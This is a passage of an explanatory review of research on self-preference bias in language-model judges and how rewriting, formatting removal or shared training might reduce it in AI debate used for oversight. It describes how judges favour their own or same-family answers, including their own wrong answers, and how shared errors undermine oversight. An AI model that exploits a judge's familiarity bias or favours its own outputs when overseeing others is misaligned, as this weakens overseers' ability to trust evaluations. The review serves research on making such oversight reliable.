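The bracket cannot exceed 1, so the gain explained by recognition cannot exceed the fall in recognition. Mistral Small's accuracy rose by 6.7 points while its recognition fell by 1.2, so recognition explains at most about a sixth of the improvement. For Kimi K2, the limit is about a third. Recognition is a better fit for GPT-OSS and GLM, whose gains and falls were all a little over 3 points, but it would have to decide nearly every verdict to account for their full gains. If the bracket were 0.63, in line with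 the correlation, recognition would explain about two-thirds of their gains.

This calculation is rough because the recognition figures cover all comparisons, while the accuracy figures cover only the harmful ones, where recognition may have fallen further. A judge might also respond to signs of authorship that it does not report when asked. Still, recognition does not easily explain Mistral Small's results. It identified its own answer far less often than chance, yet it chose its own wrong answer in 73% of the harmful cases, so something other than reported recognition must have produced most of that preference.

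The rise in accuracy could also come from discarding more inconsistent verdicts, rather than from more correct ones. Imagine 100 harmful cases in which Mistral Small chooses consistently, 27 times for its competitor and 73 times for itself. If the synonyms weaken its preference for its own answer in 20 of those 73 cases, so that its choice now depends on the order of the answers, those cases are dropped. Its accuracy then rises from 27% to 34% (27 out of 80), although the number of correct verdicts hasn't changed. In a real debate, the organisers would still need a way to settle those 20 cases.

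### Did the synonyms make the answer worse?

Swapping in synonyms could lower a judge's support for its own answer simply by making the answer worse. To check this, Mahbub and Feng had each judge also compare two other models' answers, using the same original and altered versions. If the synonyms had made the answers worse, support for them should have changed as much among these outside judges as among judges reading their own text, but it changed much less.

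The team also hired 30 people to compare the original and altered versions of 500 answers. Five people read each pair without knowing which version was which, and their 2,500 choices showed no detectable preference. The sample was too small to detect a preference below about 2 percentage points, but a difference that small could hardly explain Mistral Small's gain. OpenAI's o3 model also found little change in quality.

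These checks make it unlikely that damage to the text explains why judges are more sensitive to changes in their own answers, but they do not establish that recognition does. Changing a word usually lowers the likelihood a model assigns to its own text more than the likelihood it assigns to other text. A judge that favours likely text would therefore lower its rating of its own altered answer more than its rating of another author's, even if it could not identify who wrote either.

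Altering only the judge's answer also has a cost. The same synonyms that make a judge give up a wrong answer can make it give up a right one. If the judge's answer is the right one in a share *A* of pairs, then

change in overall accuracy = (1 − *A*) × gain when it is wrong − *A* × loss when it is right

Overall accuracy rose for six of the nine judges, by as much as 5.35 points for Llama 3.1 8B. It fell by 0.26 points for Mistral Small, 1.06 for Llama 4 Maverick and 2.80 for DeepSeek-V3. Mistral Small therefore made enough new mistakes elsewhere to cancel out its improvement in the harmful cases.

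DeepSeek-V3 seems to have lost accuracy because the synonyms reduced its support for its own answers, whether right or wrong. If that support fell by 9 points in both cases, then with *A* at 0.66, its overall accuracy would fall by 2.9 points, close to the actual figure. The same reduction would lower accuracy more for a judge that is better at answering the questions.

### Restyled code

Mahbub and Feng tested the same idea on short programming problems, where a computer can check that a rewrite leaves the substance unchanged. The judges were Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B, and all the cases were harmful. Qwen3-Coder, an outside model, rewrote the Llama solutions in a different programming style but kept their comments. The team discarded the 2% of rewritten programs whose output differed from the original's on the test cases.

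Llama 3.3 70B became more accurate against five of its six competitors. Llama 3.1 70B improved against three and stayed the same against the other three. The largest gain was in Llama 3.3 70B's judgments of its own code against GPT-3.5's, where accuracy rose from 22.73% to 54.55%. Its recognition of its own code in that comparison rose slightly, from 13.64% to 14.29%. Against Llama 3.2 1B, its accuracy rose from 66.67% to 83.33%, even though it never recognised its own code in either version.

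The samples were small. The percentages for GPT-3.5 correspond to 5 and 12 correct verdicts out of 22, and those for Llama 3.2 1B to 4 and 5 out of 6. Even so, the code results again suggest that restyling can help a judge without affecting its reported recognition. One possible reason is that a bug is easier to notice when the code is arranged in an unfamiliar way, even if the program's output is identical.

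### When the judge paraphrases its competitor

Harmful self-preference increased when Mahbub and Feng had the judge paraphrase its competitor's answer so that both answers would be in the judge's own style. Judges also became better at picking out their original answers. Mahbub and Feng had expected the opposite, because if small differences in style cause the bias, making the two answers sound alike should reduce it further.

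Their explanation is that once style no longer separated the answers, the judge relied on which answer's conclusion matched its own. That would explain the rise in recognition, because a judge can identify its own answer by checking which one reaches the conclusion it would choose.

It is less clear why self-preference should rise. Suppose that three things add up to the judge's support for its own answer: the lead in quality *q*, which is negative in a harmful case, a bonus *s* for familiar style, and a bonus *m* for agreeing with the conclusion. Paraphrasing the competitor removes the style bonus and may change the lead in quality to *q*′:

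before: *q* + *s* + *m*

after: *q*′ + *m*

The judge agreed with its own conclusion both before and after the paraphrase. If nothing else changed, removing the style bonus *s* should have lowered its support for its own answer, or left it the same if *s* was zero. For support to rise, *q*′ must exceed *q* by more than *s*, meaning that the paraphrase made the competitor's answer less convincing. This is plausible, since the judge had to restate the case for an option it had rejected. Alternatively, a judge may give its own opinion more weight when it can't use style to decide, which is closer to what Mahbub and Feng propose.

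If altering an answer made it worse, that would explain the direction of both prose results. The judge's answer lost support when the team altered it, and the competitor's answer lost support when the judge paraphrased it. For the two-word change, the checks with outside judges and human readers count against this explanation. But a full paraphrase offers many more chances to weaken an argument, and the human study tested only synonym replacements.

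The reversal is a reason not to use the judge as the rewriter, but it does not show that rewriting both answers the same way would fail. If a third party rewrote both, the judge's model family would not be wording its opponent's case, and both sides' arguments would risk being damaged. Mahbub and Feng say they did not explore the effect of altering both answers.

### How much self-preference was there to remove?

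An experiment on reducing self-preference needs judges that show self-preference to begin with. Roytburg and colleagues applied their control for confusion to the QuALITY answers before any rewriting.

| Judge | Support for its own wrong answers | Excess over other models' wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 30.0% | −6.5 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.5% | −7.6 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 35.3% | 6.5 points |

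The two small judges supported their own wrong answers less than they supported wrong answers from each of the four competitors. Scout, the third judge, supported its own more, by 5.8 to 8.0 points depending on the competitor. As with the news summaries, the replacement answers may have been more convincing than the small judges' own, which would make those judges look fairer than they are.

The re-test is consistent with Mahbub and Feng's finding that only the three larger judges showed harmful self-preference. It did not include Maverick or DeepSeek-V3 as judges, so it does not show how much of their self-preference would remain under the control.

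Llama 3.1 8B gained more overall accuracy from the synonyms than any other judge, yet Roytburg and colleagues found no self-preference in it to remove. Its improvement must have come from something else, perhaps from correcting a general tendency to misjudge wrong answers. To show that rewriting reduces self-preference, an experiment would have to alter the other models' wrong answers in the same way and check that the judge's excess preference for its own wrong answers shrinks.

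### Rewriting both answers in one style

Chen and colleagues took pairs of answers to everyday requests and had DeepSeek-V3, which belonged to neither family under test, rewrite both answers in an "attractive" or "humorous" style. They measured self-preference with the DBG score, which compares the judge's verdicts with a panel's. They removed DeepSeek-V3 from the panel because it had done the rewriting, which left GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash.

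| Judge | Competitor | Style | DBG before | DBG after | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Attractive | 18.7 points | 7.2 points | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | Attractive | 3.3 points | 1.4 points | 58% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 72B | Humorous | 8.4 points | 5.9 points | 30% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Qwen2.5 7B | Humorous | 2.0 points | 1.2 points | 40% |

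(The Llama models here are base versions, without training as assistants, while the Qwen models are the assistant versions.)

All four scores fell, but none reached zero. Chen and colleagues suggest that the content of the answers may explain some of what remained. Scores fell proportionally more in the Llama pair, but this does not show that the attractive style hides authors better, because the pairs differ in both models and style.

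Scores this small are sensitive to which models are on the panel. With all three models included, the same two Llama judges scored 21.6 and 0.4 points on their unaltered answers. Removing DeepSeek-V3 changed these scores to 18.7 and 3.3 before any rewriting. Each score moved by 2.9 points, which is more than the 1.9-point fall after rewriting for the 70B judge.

Adding the two judges' scores together avoids the problem. Write *W*ₐ(a) for the win rate that model a gives its own answers, *W*ᵦ(b) for the win rate that model b gives its own, and *G* for the panel's win rates. The panel's two win rates add up to 1, so they disappear from the sum:

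DBG(a) + DBG(b) = *W*ₐ(a) − *G*(a) + *W*ᵦ(b) − *G*(b) = *W*ₐ(a) + *W*ᵦ(b) − 1

The sum equals the gap between the two judges' verdicts on the same answers. For the Llama pair, it was 22.0 points with either panel, and rewriting reduced it to 8.6, a fall of 61%. For the Qwen pair, rewriting reduced it from 10.4 to 7.1, a fall of 32%. Regardless of the panel, the two judges in each pair disagreed less about the rewritten answers than about the originals.

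### Other reasons for the scores to fall

Two judges can agree more closely without either becoming less biased. Most of the fall in the Llama pair came from the 8B judge, whose high score may have come from guessing. Suppose this judge guesses, so that its own answers win 50% of the time regardless of quality. If they deserve to win 31.3% of the time, its score is the difference, 18.7. DeepSeek-V3 writes much better than the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, so its rewriting may have made weak answers clearer and more complete. If the rewritten answers deserved to win 42.8% of the time, the score would fall to 7.2 even though the judge was still guessing.

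If a judge were competent and had a genuine bias, its score would instead rise as the two answers became closer in quality, unless rewriting also reduced the bonus. The objection is therefore weaker for the Qwen judges, if they were competent, but their scores fell less.

Those smaller falls may also be noise. Chen and colleagues sampled 500 requests, so the fall of 0.8 points for Qwen2.5 72B is a net change of about four verdicts. They give no confidence intervals for these scores. If a judge and the panel disagree on a quarter of the requests, sampling error alone gives a single DBG score a margin of about 4.4 points either way. By that standard, only the fall of 11.5 points for Llama 3.1 8B is clearly larger than chance would produce, and guessing could explain that fall.

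In every case above, both competitors came from the judge's own family, so the experiment shows what happens when a judge compares itself with a larger or smaller model from that family. In a debate, the rewriter would more often have to hide the difference between two families, which is harder, as the classifier results of Modarres and colleagues showed.

Neither style resembles the plain, neutral prose that a debate would need. A rewriter asked to make an argument attractive may add persuasion of its own, and humour can blur the difference between a serious claim and an exaggeration. In the debate about the village pump, an attractive version of A's case might describe a family drawing water by moonlight during a power cut, so the judge would be reading the rewriter's advocacy as well as A's. These results don't show whether a plain style would remove more of the identity cues or fewer.

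### Did the rewriting preserve the meaning?

To check whether DeepSeek-V3 had changed the content of the answers, Chen and colleagues computed embeddings of the answers from the assistant version of Llama 3.1 70B before and after rewriting. They plotted the embeddings with t-SNE, which reduces them to two dimensions while trying to keep similar items close together. The two sets of points overlapped heavily, and the team concluded that rewriting had mostly changed the style.

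This supports the claim that answers stayed on topic after the rewrite, but it does not show that each statement kept its meaning. "The pump usually works during power cuts" and "the pump always works during power cuts" may have nearly identical embeddings, but the difference could decide a debate. The check also used a model that does not appear in either of the pairs above, so it could not show whether DeepSeek-V3 improved the weaker answers of the base Llama 8B model, which is the change most likely to distort the DBG scores.

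A better check would break each answer into separate claims and have people or outside models mark which ones the rewriter had kept, altered, added or dropped. It would focus on whether these changes differed between the two sides. Weakening both arguments equally would preserve their order in quality, but improving only one would change the comparison the judge is supposed to make.

### Did the rewriting hide the author or level the formatting?

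Many judges have general preferences unrelated to authorship, and uniform rewriting can remove the differences that trigger them. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) measured one such preference by showing five judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other in markdown, a simple notation for headings, bullet points and bold type. An unbiased judge should have declared a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the markdown version minus the share for the plain one, averaged over both orders of presentation. The paper also measured preference for length, using pairs in which the longer answer mostly added filler.

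| Judge | Preference for markdown | Preference for extra length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | −0.04 |

Formatting had a far larger effect than answer order, for which no judge's bias exceeded 0.04. Some of the preference for markdown may be reasonable. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 always chose it for mathematics, where a clear layout helps, but their preferences for it in creative writing were 0.25 and zero, respectively. Soumik and a volunteer compared 30 of the pairs and preferred markdown 57% of the time on average. GPT-4o was close at 53%, while the other four judges ranged from 73% to 97%. The gap is wide, but two readers are too few to establish how much formatting people want.

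A judge that prefers markdown and also writes in it can appear to prefer its own answers. Subtracting a panel's verdicts fully corrects for this only if the panel has the same preference. Suppose the judge has Claude Sonnet 4's preference for markdown, 0.68, and the panel has the average of GPT-4o's and Gemini 2.5 Flash's, 0.41. The judge always writes in markdown, its competitor always writes plain prose, and their answers are equally good. With ties split evenly, the judge gives itself a win rate of (1 + 0.68) ÷ 2, or 84%, and the panel gives it about 70.5%. The DBG score would be 13.5 points, even though the judge would have favoured anyone else's markdown just as much. Rewriting both answers in the same layout would reduce the score to zero, but anyone who recognised the content could still identify the author.

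Length can have a similar effect. In the medical rankings of Ansari and colleagues, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better, slightly more than the average self-preference of 1.22 places. Length probably matters less in Chen and colleagues' experiment, because they asked for answers of at most 200 words. But a rewriter that expands one side more than the other could introduce a new bias with judges like Llama 3.3 70B.

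Removing a judge's preference for formatting is useful to a debate organiser whether or not it counts as hiding the author, but the distinction matters when choosing how much to rewrite. If formatting causes most of the favouritism, a short program could delete the headings, bullets and bold type from both sides and leave every word of the arguments intact. Soumik recommends making the formatting uniform before judging, or telling judges to ignore it. Prompting judges to reason step by step had a limited effect in his tests, lowering Claude Sonnet 4's preference for markdown from 0.68 to 0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.76 to 0.60.

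An experiment could separate these explanations by giving judges three versions of each debate: the original, one with the formatting removed, and one fully rewritten. Judges from other model families would also read all three. If removing the formatting eliminated the favouritism, there would be little reason to risk a full rewrite. If only the full rewrite eliminated it, and the outside judges' verdicts stayed the same across all three versions, the case for uniform rewriting would be much stronger.

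### Making the writers alike instead

Chen and colleagues also tried to remove the difference in style by training the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on the same 200,000 dialogues. Each model then judged its own answers against the other's, and the DBG scores were 2.1 and 1.1 points. The developers' own assistant versions, which had received different training, scored 6.1 and 7.6 when paired with each other.

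Unlike the rewriting experiment, this one compares two different families, and the difference is large. But shared training also changes the judges. Two models that learn from the same dialogues may agree more about what makes a good answer, which would lower their self-preference scores even if each could still identify its own text. The result fits the idea that similar writing reduces self-preference, but similar taste could also explain it. Shared training would also be of little use to organisers who want debaters from different developers because those debaters reason differently.

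### Later tests with the style held constant

The newer evidence on uniform style comes from experiments that were designed to answer slightly different questions. The story-ingredient experiment by Chae and colleagues is an extreme case, because no model had written any of the wording. It found no overall self-preference without labels, but only when it excluded the two judges whose scores barely varied. The difference was 0.18 points with all ten judges and 0.003 points (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.06) without those two.

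An average near zero may also hide differences between judges. When the team let the effect vary by judge, its standard deviation was 0.41 to 0.63 points depending on the quality rated, so some judges probably still leaned towards their own selections and others away from them. The task also had no right answer and no opposing side, and rewriting did not risk damaging an argument.

Pombal and colleagues controlled for familiarity statistically instead of rewriting the answers. They grouped answers by how likely the judge found the text, then compared the judge's own answers with other models' answers within each group. Among the answers that judges found most likely, judges wrongly passed their own failed code 1.48 times as often as other models' failed code. On medical advice the ratio was only 1.03. A rewriter that made both sides equally familiar might therefore remove almost all the bias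 on medical advice but leave a good deal on code. The ratio for code was higher, at 1.88, when the judge identified the answer as its own, though here too the favourable verdict may have come before the identification.

A judge can misread a well-rewritten argument even when self-preference plays no part. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) tested whether untidy presentation explained why models mark students' mathematics badly. The researchers took 72 answers on which a judge's mark had been wrong by at least two points and rewrote them in a standard format, keeping the students' reasoning. The judge was still wrong by at least two points on 88.9% of them and marked only two (2.8%) exactly right, up from none. Some improvement was likely on a second marking anyway, because the researchers had chosen the cases with the worst errors. The judge had trouble following the students' reasoning, which the rewriting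 had not changed.

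## What advantage remains when style no longer gives the author away?

Even if a rewriter makes both sides of the pump debate read as if one person wrote them, the judge may still lean towards the side that argues for the pump it would have chosen itself. It may also find one side's line of argument easier to predict, even in neutral prose, or overlook a mistake because it would have made the same one. None of this requires the judge to recognise who wrote either side. Rewriting might reduce the advantage from predictable text, but it can do little about the judge's opinions and errors.

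### Swapping the reasons

Mahbub and Feng proposed shared belief to explain why harmful self-preference rose when judges paraphrased their competitors. They then tested this explanation against style on the same reading questions by having the judge write a reason for its competitor's option and the competitor write a reason for the judge's option.

| | Reason for the judge's option (wrong) | Reason for the competitor's option (right) |
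|---|---|---|
| Original | Written by the judge | Written by the competitor |
| Swapped | Written by the competitor | Written by the judge |

After the swap, a judge should keep choosing its own option if it mainly follows the conclusion, and switch if it mainly follows familiar writing. The three stronger judges, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3, chose the right option more often when they had written the reason for it. The two weaker judges chose it less often, as if the competitor's reason had reinforced their original mistake. Mahbub and Feng conclude that stronger judges prefer their own writing even when it supports an answer they had rejected.

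The test reveals less about shared belief than it seems to. With *q* for the lead in quality, *s* for familiar style and *m* for agreement with the conclusion, as before, the judge's support for its own option is:

before the swap: *q* + *s* + *m*

after the swap: *q*″ − *s* + *m*

Since *m* is the same in both lines, a change in the verdict does not show how large *m* is. The change comes from the style bonus moving to the other option and from any difference between *q* and *q*″.

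Differences in quality could produce both results on their own. A strong model usually writes a better case than its competitors, and after the swap its case supports the right option, so a fair judge would choose that option more often. When the judge is a weak model, its competitors' better writing supports the wrong option instead. Mahbub and Feng acknowledge that they did not control for persuasiveness.

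The swap also made each model argue for an option it had rejected, which may affect how well it argues. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had four models debate 145 subjective questions, many of them moral dilemmas. The models were more persuasive when they defended a view they already held. But when GPT-5 compared arguments written by the same model, it gave higher ratings to those that opposed the model's own view, especially for clarity and relevance.

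Having an unrelated judge read the same swapped pairs could help explain why the stronger judges' choices changed. If its choices changed just as much, the stronger judges were probably responding to better arguments. Otherwise, they were more likely responding to their own style, which a rewriter could remove.

### Why rewriting leaves shared belief in place

A rewriter can change how debater A recommends the hand pump, but it has to keep the recommendation. Mahbub and Feng argue that self-preference therefore can't be eliminated completely, because that would require the judge's verdicts to be independent of its beliefs about what is correct. They suggest the more modest goal of stopping the judge from relying too heavily on its prior beliefs.

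*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* found that harmful self-preference persisted mainly on questions the judge itself answered badly. Shared belief fits this finding particularly well, because on those questions the judge holds a wrong belief and its own answer is the one that agrees with it.

But the control used by Roytburg and colleagues suggested that shared belief is unlikely to explain all of the judges' support for their own wrong answers on the MMLU exam questions. Rewriting is more likely to reduce the support that shared belief doesn't explain.

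Longer reasoning might weaken the judge's initial belief, but the evidence conflicts. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* reports that long reasoning before the verdict reduced harmful self-preference. When Roytburg and colleagues tested step-by-step reasoning with their control for confusion, the results were inconsistent, and self-preference often rose in Qwen models and on MMLU. These increases may occur because a judge working through a question again repeats the mistake that led to its own answer.

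### Text the judge finds predictable

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each one a probability based on what came before. After "the hand pump still works when the power", a judge might give "fails" a probability of 50% and "drops" 5%. Averaging the logarithms of these probabilities over a text gives its log-probability per token. Perplexity expresses the same thing on another scale:

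perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

A perplexity of 2 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Models tend to write tokens to which they assign high probability, so their own text usually has low perplexity for them.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that judges favour low-perplexity text whoever wrote it. Training raises the probability a model gives to the text it learns from, including example answers that people preferred. High-perplexity text may therefore come from subjects the judge has rarely seen and does not fully understand. A judge could mark such text down without identifying the author, and its own text would benefit because it is usually familiar.

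Wataoka and colleagues used conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. They first measured self-preference in eight judges by comparing how often each agreed with the human vote when people preferred its own answer and when they preferred the other one. GPT-4 had the largest difference, 52 percentage points, agreeing in 94.5% of the first set of cases and 42.5% of the second.

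That measure probably overstates GPT-4's bias. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of the 2,238 comparisons. When one model is usually better, some of the few votes against it will be mistakes or matters of taste, and even an unbiased judge would disagree with many of those.

To study perplexity, the team used six open models from 2023 as judges, because OpenAI's models did not provide the necessary probabilities. They grouped pairs of answers by the difference in perplexity and compared the judges' choices with people's in each group. Five of the six judges tended to favour the answer with lower perplexity, and four did so more strongly than people.

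The team then separated the pairs that included the judge's own answer from those that did not. For four of the six judges, answers with the same perplexity advantage won about equally often in both sets, so authorship made little difference once perplexity was the same. This is the study's strongest evidence that a judge can favour its own text without recognising it. The two exceptions, Dolly and StableLM, showed no self-preference. This evidence does not cover GPT-4, the judge with the largest self-preference.

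### Likelihood and the judge's family

*Who Judges Matters* extends the idea from a judge's own text to text by other models in its family. For each answer, the team computed the judge's average log-probability per token over the first 400 characters. The average was −0.69 when the judge and author shared a family and −1.38 when they did not. These are perplexities of about 2 and 4, so the judge gave the typical token about twice the probability when the author was from its own family.

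The team then added this likelihood to a statistical model that already allowed for quality, length, similarity of style and the families involved.

| Statistical model | Family coefficient | Effect on the odds of a vote for the judge's family |
|---|---|---|
| Without likelihood | 0.299 | Multiplied by 1.35 |
| With likelihood | 0.116 | Multiplied by 1.12 |

The 61% drop in the coefficient does not mean that likelihood causes 61% of family preference. In this kind of model, adding a variable can change a coefficient even if that variable is unrelated to the family effect. Likelihood and the judge's support may also have a common cause. For example, two models trained on similar data might write alike and favor the same qualities in an answer, so likelihood would rise with support without producing it. High likelihood may also reflect a quality that the judge should reward.

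A judge can assign a text high likelihood because of what the text argues as well as how it is written. For example, a judge that would have recommended the hand pump will probably give a higher probability to the words "the hand pump is the better choice" than to the same sentence about the electric one.

The measure of style in *Who Judges Matters* can't separate the two. Similarity between the texts' embeddings did not predict the judges' votes (*p* = 0.91), but embeddings may miss particular habits, such as the use of bullet points and hedges. Token probabilities do depend on these details, so the drop in the family coefficient may partly reflect surface cues that the embeddings missed. The first 400 characters are also where a model is most likely to use a habitual opening, such as "It's worth stepping back here".

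*Who Judges Matters* found that family preference shrank but remained after allowing for likelihood (*p* = 0.006), whereas Wataoka and colleagues found almost no effect of authorship beyond perplexity in most of their judges. The remaining preference could come from shared tastes, from cues later in the answer, or from a relationship between likelihood and votes that a single number per answer does not capture.

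### What should rewriting do to the likelihood gap?

Neither study rewrote the answers, so what follows is a prediction. Suppose that the gap of 0.69 per token between family and other text comes partly from style and partly from content. If a rewriter replaces a fraction *k* of each author's style, as in the earlier model, then:

gap after rewriting = (1 − *k*) × style part + content part

If style accounts for 0.50 of the gap and content for 0.19, a rewriter with a *k* of 0.8 would shrink the gap to 0.29. The rewriter's own style would affect both sides, so it should again cancel out.

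How much rewriting changes the verdicts depends on whether likelihood causes the preference. If the entire drop from 0.299 to 0.116 is causal, and the effect shrinks in proportion to the gap, rewriting would lower the family coefficient to about 0.19. The judge's family would still have 1.21 times the odds it deserves, down from 1.35. If likelihood only accompanies a preference for certain arguments, rewriting could shrink the gap just as much without changing the verdicts.

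*Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence of what remains after style has been matched. The team studied why judges prefer answers in English, using exam questions with one right and one wrong answer. For each question, GPT-4.1 rewrote both answers in the judge's own style, and the team measured perplexity only on the words that carried the answer. When M-Prometheus 14B, a model built for judging, compared English and Chinese answers, the correlation between this perplexity difference and its preference was still about −0.3 to −0.4, which accounts for 9% to 16% of the variation in its preferences.

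Some of the remaining link is legitimate, because a judge with knowledge of the subject should assign right answers a higher probability than wrong ones. The difference in language, which a debate would not have, may also explain some of it. Even so, the result fits the prediction that a likelihood gap due to content remains after the style is matched.

An experiment on debates could record the likelihood that the judge model assigns to each side's text, before and after both sides are rewritten in the same style. If the likelihood gap and the judge's preference for its own model family both shrank, while outside judges' verdicts stayed the same, that would support the familiarity explanation. If only the gap shrank, familiar wording was probably not the cause of the preference.

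### Judges that share a debater's mistakes

A judge may favour a model because the two get the same things wrong. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this with multiple-choice questions. They compared how often two models agreed with how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

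To find observed agreement, they multiplied the probabilities that the two models gave to each option, added the products for each question and averaged over all questions. If the models are always certain, this is simply the share of questions on which they choose the same option. For questions with *n* options, chance agreement is

chance agreement = *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂) ÷ (*n* − 1)

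where *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the right option. A similarity of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. Unlike a simple count of shared failures, the measure treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

If a judge and two candidates each answer 60% of four-option questions correctly and are always certain, each candidate would agree with the judge on 41% of questions by chance. A candidate that agrees with the judge on 70% of questions has a similarity to it of 0.49, and one that agrees on 53% has a similarity of 0.20. A judge that marks an answer right whenever it matches its own, without considering style or authorship, would give the first candidate 70% and the second 53%, although they are equally accurate.

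Goel and colleagues tested for such a pattern with nine judges and 39 models on 8,707 difficult exam questions. Each model answered every question twice, once by choosing an option and once in its own words. The researchers calculated the similarity scores from the multiple-choice answers, and the judges marked the free-form answers right or wrong without seeing the solutions.

Judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this preference was deserved, because accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges. With accuracy controlled for, the correlation ranged from 0.35 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.65 for three smaller judges. For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers right and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model had been more accurate in the multiple-choice version, at 51% to 41%.

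Judges also gave higher marks to similar models outside their own family. The similarity scores are based entirely on choices between options, so this resemblance would remain even if a rewriter changed every sentence. But the study does not prove that shared errors cause the higher marks, because models that make the same mistakes may also write alike, and the judges were reading ordinary prose. Goel and colleagues note that a causal test would need a way to make a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable.

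Shared errors may become a wider problem as models improve. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. The more accurate models made mistakes that were more alike. If the trend continues, judges will share more errors with debaters from every family, so their bias will favour particular wrong answers more than particular authors. Two debaters who share the judge's error might also fail to point it out.

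### Is favouring one's own conclusion self-preference?

If a judge favours whichever debater argues for its initial answer, it is favouring the answer, not the author. Suppose the judge in the pump debate initially favours the hand pump and the two arguments are equally strong. The organisers run the debate many times and have the debaters swap sides halfway through.

| Debaters | Hand pump wins when X argues for it | Hand pump wins when Y argues for it | Advantage to X | Advantage to the hand pump |
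|---|---|---|---|---|
| X is from the judge's family, Y is not | 70% | 60% | 5 points | 15 points |
| X and Y are copies of one model | 65% | 65% | None | 15 points |

In the first row, X wins 70% of its debates for the hand pump and 40% for the electric one, an average of 55%. The 5 points above 50% are family preference. The hand pump wins 65% of the time overall, and those 15 points above 50% come from the judge's opinion. The second row has the same bias towards the hand pump even though the authors are identical. Perfect rewriting could remove the 5 points but would leave the 15.

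The two effects are harder to tell apart when debaters choose their own side. If X always chose the hand pump because it shared the judge's opinion, it would win 70% of its debates. Only 5 of the 20 points above 50% would depend on who wrote the argument, but someone might attribute all 20 to family preference.

A debater can benefit from the judge's opinion without sharing it. In experiments with subjective questions, Carro and colleagues described the judge to a debater as someone likely to disagree with it, then let the debater choose a side. The models tended to choose the judge's side. A model from the judge's family might be better at guessing the judge's opinion, because it could use its own as a guide, but any debater that guessed correctly would benefit equally.

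Under the definition used so far, favouring a familiar conclusion is not in itself self-preference, but it leads to self-preference when the judge and its own model tend to choose the same answers, as they usually do in ordinary grading.

### When should a judge keep its opinion?

A judge needs some prior knowledge to assess a debate at all. It has to know that an electric pump stops in a power cut before it can see why debater A's objection matters. Its initial opinion can also be useful evidence about the answer. Under the standard rule for updating a probability,

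odds after the debate = odds before the debate × strength of the new evidence

where the strength is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the hand pump were the right choice than if the electric pump were. If the judge initially gives the hand pump a 70% chance of being right, the odds are 7 to 3. Evidence that favours the electric pump by two to one leaves the hand pump slightly ahead, at 54%. Evidence of three to one puts the electric pump ahead, with 56%. If the judge is usually right 70% of the time when it starts with 70% confidence, requiring stronger evidence to change its mind is reasonable.

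The opposing argument starts from the purpose of debate, which is to help with questions the judge cannot reliably answer alone. A confident but mistaken judge may need more evidence than any honest debater can offer. Such a judge may also count its opinion twice, once as a starting point and again as a reason to dismiss objections. In the pump example, the electric pump's case would then have to be more than 5.4 times as strong as the hand pump's, instead of more than 2.3 times.

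Carro and colleagues found that judges held on to their opinions in later debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, where the judge had no author to prefer. They gave each judge a true or false general belief before it read a debate on a more specific claim. One false belief was that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 91% to 93% after the debate when it started with a true belief, and fell from 13% to 8% when it started with a false one.

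A single consultant had the opposite effect on Claude Sonnet 4. Its accuracy rose from 11% to 21% when its belief was false and fell from 92% to 75% when the belief was true. Perhaps the second debater gave the judge arguments for what it already believed. Or Claude may have been following the instruction in its prompt rather than holding an opinion of its own.

Other judges were easier to correct. When Gemini 2.5 Pro began with a false belief, its accuracy rose from 4% to 20% after the debate. Human judges, about half of whom began with a false belief, improved from 41% to 58% overall. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream views on COVID-19 gained more accuracy from debate than people with sceptical views, so prior beliefs can also limit how much debate helps human judges.

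*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) identifies conditions under which a judge does change its mind. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker judge from the same developer decided whether it was correct. Hearing both sides, rather than only the proposer, raised the judge's average F1 score across correct and incorrect solutions by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models. Most of the gain came from rejecting wrong solutions that the judge would otherwise have accepted.

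In those three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objection without checking it. A judge can therefore overcome a shared mistake if a debater gives it something it can verify, such as an input that makes a program fail. A rewriter has to preserve such details, because an objection reduced to "the program may be unreliable" would give the judge little reason to change its mind.

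## How should a debate be set up when judge and debater may share a family?

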